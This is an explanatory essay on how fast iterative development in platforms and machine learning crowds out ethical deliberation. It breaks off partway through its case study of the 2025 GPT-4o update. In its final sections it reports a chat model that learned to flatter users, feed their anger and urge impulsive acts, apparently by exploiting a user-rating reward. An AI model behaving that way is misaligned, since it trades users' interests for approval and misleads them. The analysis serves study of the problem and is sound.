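# Why fast, iterative technical development leaves little room for ethical deliberation, and what has been tried

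## What is ethical deliberation in technical work, and where could it take place?

Technology companies build most digital platforms, and many of the machine learning systems inside them, in short cycles. A team makes a change, measures what happens, releases or drops the change, and starts again. During this iterative development, engineers also make choices that affect other people, such as what a user sees first in the morning, how long a company keeps a deleted photograph, and which applicants a model gives low scores. Ethical deliberation means reasoning together about whose interests and which values such a choice affects, while the choice can still change. Philosophers, social scientists and engineers have spent about two decades writing codes, methods and frameworks to bring it into technical work. Yet Gogoll (2026) observes in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* that ethical concerns still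 often fail to shape the decisions that determine what software does.

Take a team that looks after the feed of a social media platform, the scrolling list of posts that greets each user. For every candidate post, a model estimates the chance that this user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The ranking software multiplies each estimate by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(comment) × P(comment) + w(share) × P(share) + …

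The highest-scoring items go to the top of the feed. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. It describes a weighted sum of this kind as the typical core of a feed, often with hundreds of other terms around it.

Suppose a calm post about a school budget has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, while a post insulting one party's voters has a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a comment. If a comment counts as much as thirty likes, the insulting post ranks higher, with a score of 1.54 to 0.40. If a comment counts the same as a like, the budget post ranks higher, with 0.11 to 0.09. The ranking flips at a weight of 1.5. The team then proposes to cut the weights on comments and shares for political posts. Facebook made a similar change in 2021,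 and two other platforms at the workshop reported that they also ranked political and health posts differently.

### Deliberation, compliance, review and testing

A team that deliberates over this change asks who stands to lose by it and whether the loss is fair. A tenants' group with no advertising budget may depend on shares to reach anyone. People who face abuse in comment threads may welcome fewer of them. Some users enjoy political arguments and would resent a platform that decided they should see fewer of them. Nobody knows the answer at the start, and the discussion counts as deliberation only if it could end with a different weight, a narrower scope or no launch.

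Compliance means following rules that someone else has already set. An engineer checks whether a change breaks a privacy statute or a company policy, and if it breaks neither, the check ends there. Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham, in *Midstream Modulation of Technology* (2006), describe conformity to technical rules and standards as the only real participation that older forms of regulation required of scientists and engineers.

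In ethics review, people outside the team make the judgement, usually at a fixed point and against set criteria, as when a university's institutional review board approves a study on human subjects. A review panel might read a description of the feed change once, before any user sees the change. Safety testing against fixed criteria needs no panel. The team writes down a limit in advance, such as a rise of no more than 0.1% in views of rule-breaking posts, then runs the test to see whether the change passes.

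Zuber, Kacianka and colleagues (2021), in *Empowered and Embedded*, call safety analysis, security analysis and technology assessment a "reduced version" of ethical deliberation. They argue that checklists are not enough because general values do not determine particular designs. A code of conduct may list privacy, but the team must still work out whether privacy in its project means limiting which colleagues can see the data or keeping outsiders from seeing it. Codes also rarely include a method for weighing privacy against the other values they list.

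This contrast is easy to overstate. Someone may have deliberated before writing 0.1% into the test, and a good review panel can reason as openly as any team. Fixed criteria also give repeatable results and let people end an argument. For the feed team, the important thing is whether the question is still open when the people who can change the design discuss it.

### One change, two cycles

In Scrum, a widely used agile method, the feed change begins as an entry in the backlog, a ranked list of jobs. A product owner, who is responsible for the product's value, keeps the list. At a planning meeting, the team picks jobs for the next sprint, a fixed period that often lasts two weeks. Engineers write the code and show the finished work at a review. The platform then runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new ranking to a random group of users, leaves another group on the old one and compares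 what the two groups do. Cunningham and colleagues report that tests that inform a launch typically run for one to two weeks. If the results look good, the team releases the change to everybody, holds a retrospective on how the work went and returns to the backlog.

Technical teams make choices about values during development but call them by other names. When a team prioritises its backlog, it judges whose problems deserve attention first. When it sets the threshold at which a classifier labels a post "political", it helps define what counts as political, and that definition may reduce the reach of a union's strike notice. A/B tests require a choice of outcomes to compare, and platforms have aims at several levels. The company has overall goals such as revenue or daily users. Teams have goals that they measure over six to twelve months, against a group of users who never received the new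 features. Launch decisions depend on short-run figures such as clicks, views and quality scores, and the ranking formula contains only predictions and weights. If an executive wants people to be better informed, someone has to find a proxy for that aim at every level before it can affect how posts are ranked.

The model that supplies P(comment) has its own development cycle. Engineers gather and clean data, in this case records of what users did with earlier posts. For some models, they also pay people to label examples, for instance as abusive or harmless. They choose an objective, which is the quantity that training should increase or decrease, and train the model by adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions fit the data. They then evaluate it on data held out of training, try it on a small share of users and release it. New records of user behaviour go into the next round.

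A small group usually decides what data goes into a model, without consulting anybody else, according to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026). If a team building a feed discards the records of people who seldom log in, the model learns the habits of those who log in often. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) puts the choice of metric among the first decisions in a new task, since a team that optimises the wrong measure can end up with a system that serves users poorly. The same guide recommends separate results by gender, age and other groups, because an average would hide the differences between them.

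A filter for abusive comments can be judged by its precision, the share of the comments it removes that were abusive, and its recall, the share of all abusive comments that it removes. Raising one usually lowers the other, so somebody decides how many innocent comments to lose for each abusive one caught. Many engineers report a single score that gives both equal importance, which is also a decision about that trade-off. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) argues more generally that technical choices carry values because they promote characteristics that the builders think desirable.

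Even the limited test involves a trade-off. *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (2024) treats an evaluation as a balance between the information a team expects to gain, the harm the evaluation may do and the resources it uses. A larger trial of the new feed would teach the team more but expose more people to any flaws in it.

### Values written as numbers

Ranking weights are the clearest case. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that on 13 August 2026 X, formerly Twitter, published the working weights of its feed, in which copying a post's link counts forty times as much as a like. An earlier release, in 2023, had different weights. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, quotes a reading of that code in which a reply was worth 27 retweets, a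 reply that the author answered was worth 75 retweets, and a like was worth half a retweet.

Measurement leaves room for choice in setting these weights. An engineer might object that the right weight is simply whichever one keeps users coming back, but somebody chose that aim, and Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to estimate the weights that would maximise long-term use. Experiments need to be so large and long that a platform can try only a few combinations, and data from ordinary use carry biases that analysts cannot credibly remove. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a feed that weights posts by users' own values, which still requires a value judgement about how heavily those values should count if people may then see only views they already share.

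Engineers may not recognize that a technical decision raises an ethical question. Gogoll gives the example of a cache, a store of copies that speeds up a system, which keeps a user's data for 72 hours after the user has asked for its deletion. The developer sees a trade-off between storage cost and performance, and because that description is complete as engineering, has no prompt to look for another. Debugging logs that record what users did similarly look like prudent maintenance. In both cases, the privacy question never comes up. The examples are constructed, and Gogoll leaves it to others to test the suggestion that long experience may make such blindness worse. But the argument matters for defining deliberation, because people cannot reason together about a choice that none of them has noticed.

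### Upstream, midstream and downstream

Fisher and colleagues name three stages at which deliberation could happen. Governments, funders and executives decide what to authorise (upstream), scientists and engineers decide how to carry it out (midstream), and users, buyers and regulators decide whether to adopt the result (downstream). For the feed, the upstream decision was to run a ranked feed and pay for it with advertising. The weights, the classifier and the A/B test are midstream. The user who scrolls or leaves and the regulator who reads the complaints are downstream.

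Fisher and colleagues concede that the metaphor suggests a one-way flow, while research results also alter funding and social pressures alter research. They had nanotechnology laboratories in mind. The stages overlap even more on a platform, because work continues after release. Data on user behaviour arrive within hours, and the team is midstream again by the next sprint.

The interest in the middle stage comes largely from a problem that David Collingridge, a scholar of technology and society, set out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in the life of a technology, people can still change it, but they cannot know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control "has become costly and slow", as quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018). Collingridge's own example, recounted in *Collingridge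 and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996), was the car. In 1908 its design was easy to alter, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Later these problems were obvious, but too many other things had come to depend on the car as it was.

Collingridge thought it was hopeless to try to forecast better. He recommended making decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and easily, and undo with little loss. By that standard, iterative development seems to be the solution. For example, an engineer can restore an old ranking weight in an afternoon, because it is a single number.

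Discovering harm is the harder part, because somebody has to be measuring it, and a two-week comparison of clicks will not reveal a slow change in what a town's residents know about their council. Undoing a change to the ranking also gets harder once people have arranged their affairs around it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how groups with an interest in keeping a technology gather around it and obstruct later control. Feeds attract such groups. A 2019 Facebook analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that many of the most popular US pages and groups for African American, Christian and Native American users had administrators abroad, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia. Their main tactic was to copy and repost material that had already drawn high engagement.

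Croy raises a different difficulty. Correctability costs money, especially for monitoring, and nobody can say how much is worth spending on it without some of the foresight that Collingridge had ruled out. Croy answers that prediction is a matter of degree and that most technologies are at neither extreme. This seems right for the feed team, which has changed the comment weight four times and knows a fair amount about what a fifth change will do. It is also the argument for intervening midstream, where Fisher and colleagues see a possible chance to influence technology more concretely than upstream and more flexibly than downstream, though they warn that real opportunities to change course may be few.

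Socio-technical integration is the work of bringing social and ethical considerations into core technical decisions. *Mapping the Integrative Field* (Fisher, O'Rourke and colleagues, 2015) surveys many ways of doing this, including a family of approaches called Socio-Technical Integration Research, which places a social scientist beside the engineers.

### Responsible innovation

Responsible innovation, an approach that has spread through European and American research policy, directly addresses Collingridge's problem. In 2013, Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten gave it a now-standard form with four commitments. Anticipation means exploring what might happen without claiming to predict it. Reflexivity means examining the purposes and assumptions that institutions and individuals bring to the work. Inclusion, which a closely related text calls deliberation, means listening to people outside the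 usual circle. Responsiveness means being able to change direction in response to what people learn.

On the feed team, anticipation would include asking what the operators of those copied pages will do once comments count for less. Reflexivity would mean asking whether the team wants to calm politics or reassure advertisers. Inclusion would mean consulting the tenants' group. Responsiveness would mean that the group's objection could still change the weight given to comments, and without it the other three would not affect the decision.

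Genus and Stirling worry that responsible innovation can be reduced in practice to asking how to carry out a course already chosen, and they find little about power in its literature. Their worry applies to product work, where a team can thoroughly discuss how much weight comments should have in ranking a feed without ever asking whether predicted engagement should order the feed at all.

Such discussions may be rare for three main reasons, which have to be tested against evidence. The obvious one is pace, since a sprint full of planned tasks leaves no time for an open question. Another is incentives. Companies may reward launches and measured growth, and in interviews reported in the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), engineers recognised ethical risks but often lacked the authority, incentives or support to act on them. The third is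 a lack of structure. Even engineers with time and goodwill may have no structured way to examine the social side of a choice, no regular occasion to do so and nobody whose job is to raise the question. These reasons are easily confused in practice. A team that says it lacks time may actually lack a reason to hold the discussion, in which case giving it more time would not help.

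## Why does a fast iterative cycle leave so little room for deliberation?

A fast cycle can crowd out ethical deliberation in four ways. Reviewers may be unable to keep up with the work. Each change may look too small to bring to them. Someone may have settled the aim before the sprint began. Engineers may also see a choice as purely technical and find nothing to discuss. Hiring more reviewers would help with the first problem but do little about the other three.

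### Reviews that take longer than a sprint

Scrum limits the time for discussion. According to Zuber and colleagues, the planning meeting for a two-week sprint should last four hours. If the feed team makes, for illustration, ten changes a week, it has twenty to plan in each meeting. That allows twelve minutes for each change, including all the technical questions.

The team could send its changes to reviewers outside the team instead. Suppose each review takes three weeks. Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, gives the average number of changes under review at any time:

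changes under review = arrivals per week × weeks in review = 10 × 3 = 30

On any given day, the changes under review are those that arrived in the past three weeks. Little's law applies to a stable queue, in which reviewers finish as many changes as they receive.

The delay matters mainly because, in iterative development, a team uses the result of one change to choose the next. If the thirty changes were unrelated, each would launch three weeks late, but the team would still launch ten a week. When each test depends on the last, a team running two-week tests can learn from 26 of them in a year, but only about ten if a three-week review comes before each one. The team could keep building while it waits, but the reviewers would then be judging a version of the feed that the engineers had already changed. If the reviewers objected to a new comment weight, the team would also have to rework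 whatever it had since built on that weight.

Suppose a team submits ten changes a week and the reviewers can clear only four. The backlog grows by six a week and reaches 72 by the end of a 12-week quarter. A change submitted then would wait 18 weeks for review. A manager with a launch date would probably exempt most changes long before that, or press the reviewers to approve them faster.

Security work offers some evidence of how teams respond to such pressure. In *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development*, Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues (2026) reviewed writing on why developers slow down. They report that security may lose priority when time is tight, especially where people see it as a cost with no real gain. They also found that a lack of time can lead projects to put technical work ahead of ethical deliberation.

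### Small changes that add up

The feed team can remove its backlog by sending only one change in five to review. The reviewers then receive two changes a week, well within their capacity, while the other eight launch without review, for a total of 96 over the quarter. If the team chooses which changes to send at random, any particular harmful change has an 80% chance of launching without review. A team is more likely to send the biggest changes, in which case reviewers never see the small ones.

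Suppose each of the 96 changes raises views of abusive comments by 0.1%. Each change passes a test that allows a rise of up to 0.1%, and a two-week experiment may not be able to distinguish such a small effect from chance. Together, the changes raise views by about 10% (1.001^96 ≈ 1.10), an increase that a reviewer would want to discuss if it came from a single proposal.

Small effects can also cancel out, but they are more likely to accumulate when the same criterion decides every launch. If heated threads attract comments, and extra comments help a change to launch, then changes that make threads slightly more heated will launch more often than changes that calm them. A long-run comparison with users who never received the changes can reveal the total effect, but only on outcomes that somebody decided to record, and it cannot show which of the 96 changes caused the harm.

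Short cycles may also narrow what engineers pay attention to. Gogoll argues that each sprint focuses the team on what it can ship in that cycle, and that this focus on the present hides the ethical significance of the work. Gogoll cites Olsson and Väänänen, who argued in 2021 that the structure of agile development discourages teams from pausing to assess their basic assumptions. The argument is plausible, but Gogoll derives it from theories of how organisations make sense of their work and does not measure teams with longer and shorter sprints.

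### Aims that someone has already fixed

The accumulation would matter less if teams regularly asked what all the changes were for. That question falls mostly to the product owner. Backlog entries are often user stories, short descriptions of something a user wants the product to do. In one for the feed, a user might want to see more comments from friends. Morrison and Wallace point out in *Disrupting Assumptions About Technology and Ethics in Engineering and Computing Education* (*IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, 2022) that user stories always focus on functionality and that only certain people get to write them. Someone who never joined the platform is not a user, so she is unlikely to appear in a story even if her neighbours discuss her there.

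By the time the engineers estimate the work, success is already defined as more comments between friends. They can object that the feature will take too long or that the database cannot support it. An engineer who doubts that the feed should encourage more comments at all has to raise a question outside the meeting's purpose.

Zuber and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty. In the 2001 Agile Manifesto, Kent Beck and other developers ask teams to collaborate with customers and respond to change, but they do not address ethics or explicitly include the public interest. Zuber and colleagues suggest that a product owner could also represent government bodies or campaign groups with a stake in the product, which might at least put the neighbour on the list.

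Gogoll sees promise in Sprint 0, the preparatory period before the regular sprints, as a time for a team to discuss the values of its field, such as healing in medicine or students' agency in education. But the product owner, who has to carry that discussion into the technical work, typically does not know the details of the code. A developer who knows that a function silently discards faulty records will not mention it unless they already see why it matters. Gogoll also expects the effect of Sprint 0 to fade as new technical decisions accumulate, and proposes "ethical interrupts", recurring stops at which the team returns to its basic questions.

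Teams on slow projects also fix their aims in advance, often more rigidly than agile teams, which can reorder their backlog or drop a requirement every two weeks. But during a sprint, an agile team concentrates on the tasks it has accepted. A member who doubts the aim has to wait for the next planning meeting, where the team has four hours to discuss that doubt and twenty new changes.

### Technical choices that do not look ethical

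Longer meetings would not help engineers who see nothing to discuss. Gogoll calls the wider problem the ethical knowledge gap. An organisation may have all the knowledge it needs for an ethical decision, but the person making the decision lacks it. Gogoll attributes the gap to three mechanisms.

The knowledge needed for ethical deliberation is scattered among people with different jobs. Gogoll takes this idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that no central planner could gather the local knowledge needed to run an economy, but that prices let people coordinate without doing so. Companies have rough substitutes for prices, such as budgets and performance targets, but nothing comparable for ethical information. For example, a cache that keeps deleted data does not show up in these measures until it has caused harm outside the company.

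Engineers also lack categories that connect a technical detail to its effect on people, which Gogoll calls an interpretive deficit. The third mechanism is credibility attenuation, in which a warning carries less weight when it comes from someone whose role does not include ethics. An organisation may trust a developer on how the cache works but discount the same developer's view of how it affects users.

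A hypothetical example shows how the three combine. An insurance company builds a data pipeline to calculate customers' risk scores. One step converts home addresses into statistics about the surrounding census block, which correlate strongly with race and income. Nobody at the company knows all the facts that bear on this step. The data engineer knows about the correlation. The actuaries know that the scores will set prices for health and life insurance. The lawyers know that many jurisdictions prohibit using race in pricing and that the law on substitutes for race is unclear. The marketing staff know that the company advertises its fairness, and the managers know that it ought to avoid such substitutes.

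The engineer sees the census data as just a feature that improves predictions. If the engineer does make the connection and raises it, a colleague may ask for a statistical analysis, which turns an objection to the design into a measurement task. Someone else may refer it to the lawyers, who do not understand the conversion step and advise caution. Or the team may decide that it only builds the model and that the actuaries are responsible for its use. Engineers who have seen this happen may stop raising concerns.

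Gogoll expresses the gap as a formula. Let R be the number of ethically relevant connections between technical facts and their context, and U the number that actually influence the decision. The gap is then

G = 1 − U/R

In Gogoll's invented example, a decision involves ten such connections. Six are visible to somebody in the organisation, employees recognise three of those, and one receives enough attention to affect the outcome. The gap is 1 − 1/10, or 0.9.

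Gogoll concludes that removing only one mechanism brings no net improvement. That seems too strong, even on these numbers. Suppose training lets employees recognise all six visible connections, and colleagues still act on a third of what they hear. Two connections then influence the decision, and the gap falls to 0.8. If colleagues instead acted on all three connections that employees already recognise, the gap would fall to 0.7. Each remedy narrows the gap, although none closes it alone. These numbers don't measure the gap in real companies, where nobody has counted the connections.

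### The case for agile methods

Zuber and colleagues believe that agile development is well suited to ethical deliberation. One of their five reasons is that it is already widespread. In a 2020 industry survey, 95% of respondents said their organisations used agile methods, although many may have adopted only parts of them. A company can therefore add ethics to meetings its engineers already attend. It might extend a short daily meeting once a fortnight, or write user stories about the experience of minorities.

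Their second reason is that flat hierarchies give developers some freedom to act on their conclusions. People who can decide how to do their work are more likely to take responsibility for it, whereas an engineer who must follow a detailed specification has little reason to question it. Gogoll agrees that this freedom helps, because developers who have it are more likely to be heard on ethical matters. The third reason is teamwork. Agile teams constantly share what they know, which helps them notice problems that arise when one person's code interacts with another's.

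The remaining reasons come from the short cycle. Every sprint should end with a working version of the product, so people can discuss something concrete instead of speculating. Ethical discussion could also continue forever, and a conscientious team may feel that it has never done enough. The end of the sprint forces the team either to accept that it has considered the question well enough or to deliberately carry it into the next sprint.

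Much of the evidence Zuber and colleagues cite for this is about motivation and trust at work. In one laboratory experiment, people who preferred an ethical workplace performed better when they were responsible for making it ethical than when someone else imposed it. This supports giving engineers autonomy but does not show that they will use it to discuss other people's interests. Zuber and colleagues also accept that agile methods suit small teams building websites or phone apps better than companies that make braking systems. Gogoll and Zuber have since developed the idea into a scheme with phases for identifying values, deliberating and implementing the result.

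Morrison and Wallace, a philosopher and a computer scientist who teach ethics to engineering students, were also drawn to the resemblance between an ethics method and iterative software development. They use the Ethical Cycle, a method by the philosophers van de Poel and Royakkers in which students state a moral problem, analyse it, list possible actions, evaluate them and reflect, returning to earlier steps as they learn more. The resemblance gives students confidence, but Morrison and Wallace had already warned in an earlier paper, *Iteration and inquiry* (2021), that it could lead them to equate ethics with functionality or to expect every moral problem to have a solution.

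Their 2022 article argues that the two kinds of iteration fit together poorly. A founding book on Scrum tells teams to remove "noise" so that work can proceed in a straight line. Its cover shows the names of colours printed in distracting colours, which slow the reader down. Students enjoy the flow of concentrating on functionality, but in an ethical inquiry, what seems like a distraction may turn out to be the most important fact.

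Students in Wallace's class discussed the US Census Bureau's use of differential privacy, which protects individuals by slightly altering published statistics. One student began by listing the government, the American people and researchers as the stakeholders. A classmate then brought up minority groups, which the technique would affect most. By the end, the first student's main objection to the technique was that it misrepresented those groups. Refining the original answer would not have led to this objection, because that answer left minority groups out. Morrison and Wallace describe such evidence from their classes as anecdotal.

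Other students reported that they felt pressure from the Ethical Cycle to settle on an acceptable action, and that they felt pressure to choose between two options by counting how many ethical theories supported each. A deadline can thus end a discussion before anybody has changed their mind. Morrison and Wallace seem right about the sprint, in which the team has promised to finish certain tasks. Their argument is weaker for planning meetings and retrospectives, where teams are supposed to reconsider their work. Those meetings could take up an ethical question if somebody raised one and the rest were willing to change the backlog because of it.

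### What a rollback can undo

Another advantage of short cycles is that a team can quickly withdraw a mistake. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days, after users complained that it flattered them. If engineers can repair harm that easily, long discussions before launch may be a waste of time.

The feed team can correct the ranking from that afternoon onwards by restoring the old comment weight, but this does nothing for people who received abuse while the new weight was in force. A union's strike notice that few members saw is useless once the strike is over, and fixing a log does not erase personal data that someone has already copied from it. The insurance company could recalculate its prices and send refunds, but these would come too late for a person who could not afford cover and fell ill.

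Machine learning can also make a faulty ranking harder to undo. The platform recorded what users did under that ranking, and those records may go into the next round of training. Even after restoring the old weight, the engineers could end up with a model that has learned from the faulty period, unless they find and exclude the data.

The team may also see no reason to roll back a harmful change. A bug that crashes the app will show up within minutes, but adding census data to the insurance pipeline improves the model's predictions, so every figure the engineers watch might look better afterward. Being able to correct mistakes quickly is a good reason to skip lengthy deliberation over a new button, or over a spam filter that keeps the messages it removes, but not over a change whose harm is hard to see or permanent.

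### How much time is enough?

Reichel and colleagues conclude that a company can't use a general rule to set in advance how much time each choice should get. They distinguish speed, the amount of software a team produces per unit of time, from pace, how that speed is distributed over the course of the work. A team can write code quickly for most of the week and stop before a decision that would be hard to reverse.

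Researchers searched three academic databases and Google for writing on why people intentionally slow down software development. The search terms included "slow programming movement" and phrases borrowed from other movements, such as slow food and slow science. They selected 20 sources, eight academic and twelve from outside academic publishing, and grouped what they found into five themes: improving quality, making software last, making room for care and ethics, resisting the assumption that faster is better, and finding a pace that suits the situation.

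Most of the material on ethics came from research on human-computer interaction. One case study described designers who had to respond to urgent crises while also building trust with community partners, which takes time. Another source found that high quality standards could help a team identify and address ethical concerns. Two sources defended rapid development in markets where companies have to respond quickly to compete.

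A search for slow software will mostly find people who favour it, so the review is better evidence of the reasons for slowing down than of how often slowing down improves a decision. Reichel and colleagues also conclude that people must continually negotiate how much time is sufficient, and this conclusion depends little on that bias. The time a decision needs depends on the problem, the people affected and the urgency, and a team learns much of this only as it works. For example, two hours per change would be excessive for a new button and probably too little for the comment weight.

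When a team negotiates time for deliberation, the person who wants to ship on Friday has an advantage. They can point to a definite drawback of waiting, while a colleague who wants to talk to the tenants' group cannot promise that the conversation will reveal anything. A fixed minimum time for deliberation would sometimes be wasted, but the colleague would not have to win the same argument every sprint. This supports the scheduled meetings that Zuber and colleagues recommend, although a schedule cannot guarantee that the meetings are long enough.

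### AI agents raise the tempo

AI coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, make it harder to fit in deliberation. When developers write code themselves, they do at least some of their thinking as they write. Reichel and colleagues observe that agents separate the thinking from the writing. An agent can add a feature quickly, but people still need time to consider whether the feature is worth having and whose interests it affects.

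The change has been fast at OpenAI. The company's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs for problems but only 25% of those to write the code that runs models for users. As EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes, OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise does not measure improved ability alone.

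OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), found that by mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Experiments per active experimenter had reached a record, partly because researchers had more computing power. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. The report predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a larger share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. Deciding whose interests should count is likely to be one of these bottlenecks.

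*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot by the evaluation group METR, measured the change in speed more directly. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active work to speed up a program that trains a model. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot used only one task, so the figure may not carry over to other work.

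Code that arrives this easily can go unreviewed. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can examine before it enters the product. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared requests from agents and people in the same projects and found that agents' requests frequently received no review. When they were reviewed, it was mostly by other agents or by a mixture of agents and people. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects accepted agents' requests faster than human ones in every month it examined, although the share that received a review was rising. This second study covers only public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and cannot establish why agents' requests were accepted faster.

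Reviewers seem to have more to discuss when an AI agent wrote the code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on code written by people. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research that links AI contributions to greater pressure on reviewers, and describes projects that now require contributors to disclose their use of AI and remain accountable for the result. These studies concern faults in code and barely address ethics, but an ethics reviewer would face the same flow of changes, usually with less knowledge of the code.

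If agents doubled the feed team's output to twenty changes a week and the reviewers still cleared four, trying to review everything would leave a backlog of 192 changes by the end of the quarter. Reviewing one in five would take all of the reviewers' time and let 192 changes through unreviewed, twice as many as before. Agents could also help shorten the queue by reading every change and flagging the few that people ought to discuss, provided that someone had told the agents what to look for and had time to respond.

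Reichel and colleagues propose stopping agents at selected points. If an agent chooses an outside software library and then builds several components and tests that rely on it, a developer who reviews the finished work can reject the library only by discarding much of the rest. Stopping the agent earlier would avoid that waste, but the developer might not yet know enough to judge the choice. This is Collingridge's problem occurring within an afternoon, and the paper offers a plan for studying it but no results so far. The proposal also requires the team to know which decisions are consequential enough to justify a stop, and an engineer who sees the 72-hour cache as a matter of storage costs would have let the agent continue.

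## What happens when launch metrics and human judgement disagree?

Sometimes an engineer or tester raises a problem before launch and the company launches anyway. This tends to happen when metrics support launching and the objection rests on someone's judgement.

Suppose the feed team tests a new comment weight for two weeks, and comments rise by 0.8%, plus or minus 0.3 percentage points. The team had agreed to launch if comments rose and no other figure on its list fell, and its target for the quarter is a 2% rise. Meanwhile, a colleague has read a few hundred threads and thinks people have become nastier to each other, but she cannot say by how much. Nobody decided beforehand how much nastier would be too much, so even reading a thousand more threads would not give her grounds to stop the launch under the team's rule.

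The manager is also more likely to have to answer for wrongly holding the change back than for wrongly launching it. If she holds it back, the 0.8% will be missing from the quarter's results and somebody will ask why. If she launches it and her colleague was right, the harm may never appear in any figure that people connect with the team.

There are good reasons to prefer measurements, since engineers like their own features, executives like their own opinions, and an A/B test can show that both are wrong. But the test may not measure what a colleague is worried about. Lambert (2025) argues in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that AI researchers are especially prone to overlook this. Their core skill is improving scores on good benchmarks, and they have so many scores to look at that they can easily assume the scores cover everything.

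### The GPT-4o update

Lambert was writing about the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives an unusually detailed account of how the company came to release a model that flattered its users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

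OpenAI's engineers test many small adjustments to training separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate it. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

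A small example shows how such a signal could change the model. Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan, and the total reward is

reward = primary signal + w × thumbs signal

A frank answer might score 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs score is multiplied by a weight w and added to the primary score, the frank answer gets the higher reward when w is below 0.5, and the flattering answer does when w is above 0.5. OpenAI believes that something like this happened, and that the changes in the update together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Lambert suspects that the thumbs signal was also easy to exploit, since reinforcement learning tends to increase whichever reward is easiest to increase. He quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same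 person writes the prompt and rates the answer, as ChatGPT's users do.

The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have added to the sycophancy once they were combined. Harm from interacting changes is harder to catch than small harms that add up, because even a perfect measurement of each change would miss it. Only a test of the combined model could reveal it.

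OpenAI tested the combined model offline on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Its own experts also spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users. The company also had some tests for hallucination and deception, which it used mainly to track progress. Finally, it ran an A/B test with a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of responses and how they used the product.

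None of these checks measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Company researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The A/B test was a poor substitute for a sycophancy test because it counted the same kind of clicks that the new reward signal had trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to flatter people for a thumbs-up could be expected to do well.

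*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The company had narrowed many candidate models down to a handful, including one known internally as HH. In the A/B test, users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

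The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly" off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the people who decided to launch could have learned what worried the testers by asking them. In OpenAI's version, the company had only a vague unease to weigh against good results on everything else, and it launched because the users who tried the model liked it.

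### What the good results were worth

The results hardly conflicted with the testers' unease, because people enjoy flattery and users would be expected to like a flattering model. OpenAI nevertheless treated the results as strong evidence for the update and the unease as weak evidence against it.

In an invented example, one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they flag 8 faulty ones and 18 sound ones, so a flagged update has a 31% chance of being faulty. If the fault is flattery, faulty updates might do well in the A/B test 90% of the time, compared with 60% for sound ones. About 7 of the faulty flagged updates and 11 of the sound ones would then do well. A flagged update that does well therefore has a 40% chance of being faulty, so in this example the good result makes the testers'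 worry more likely to be correct.

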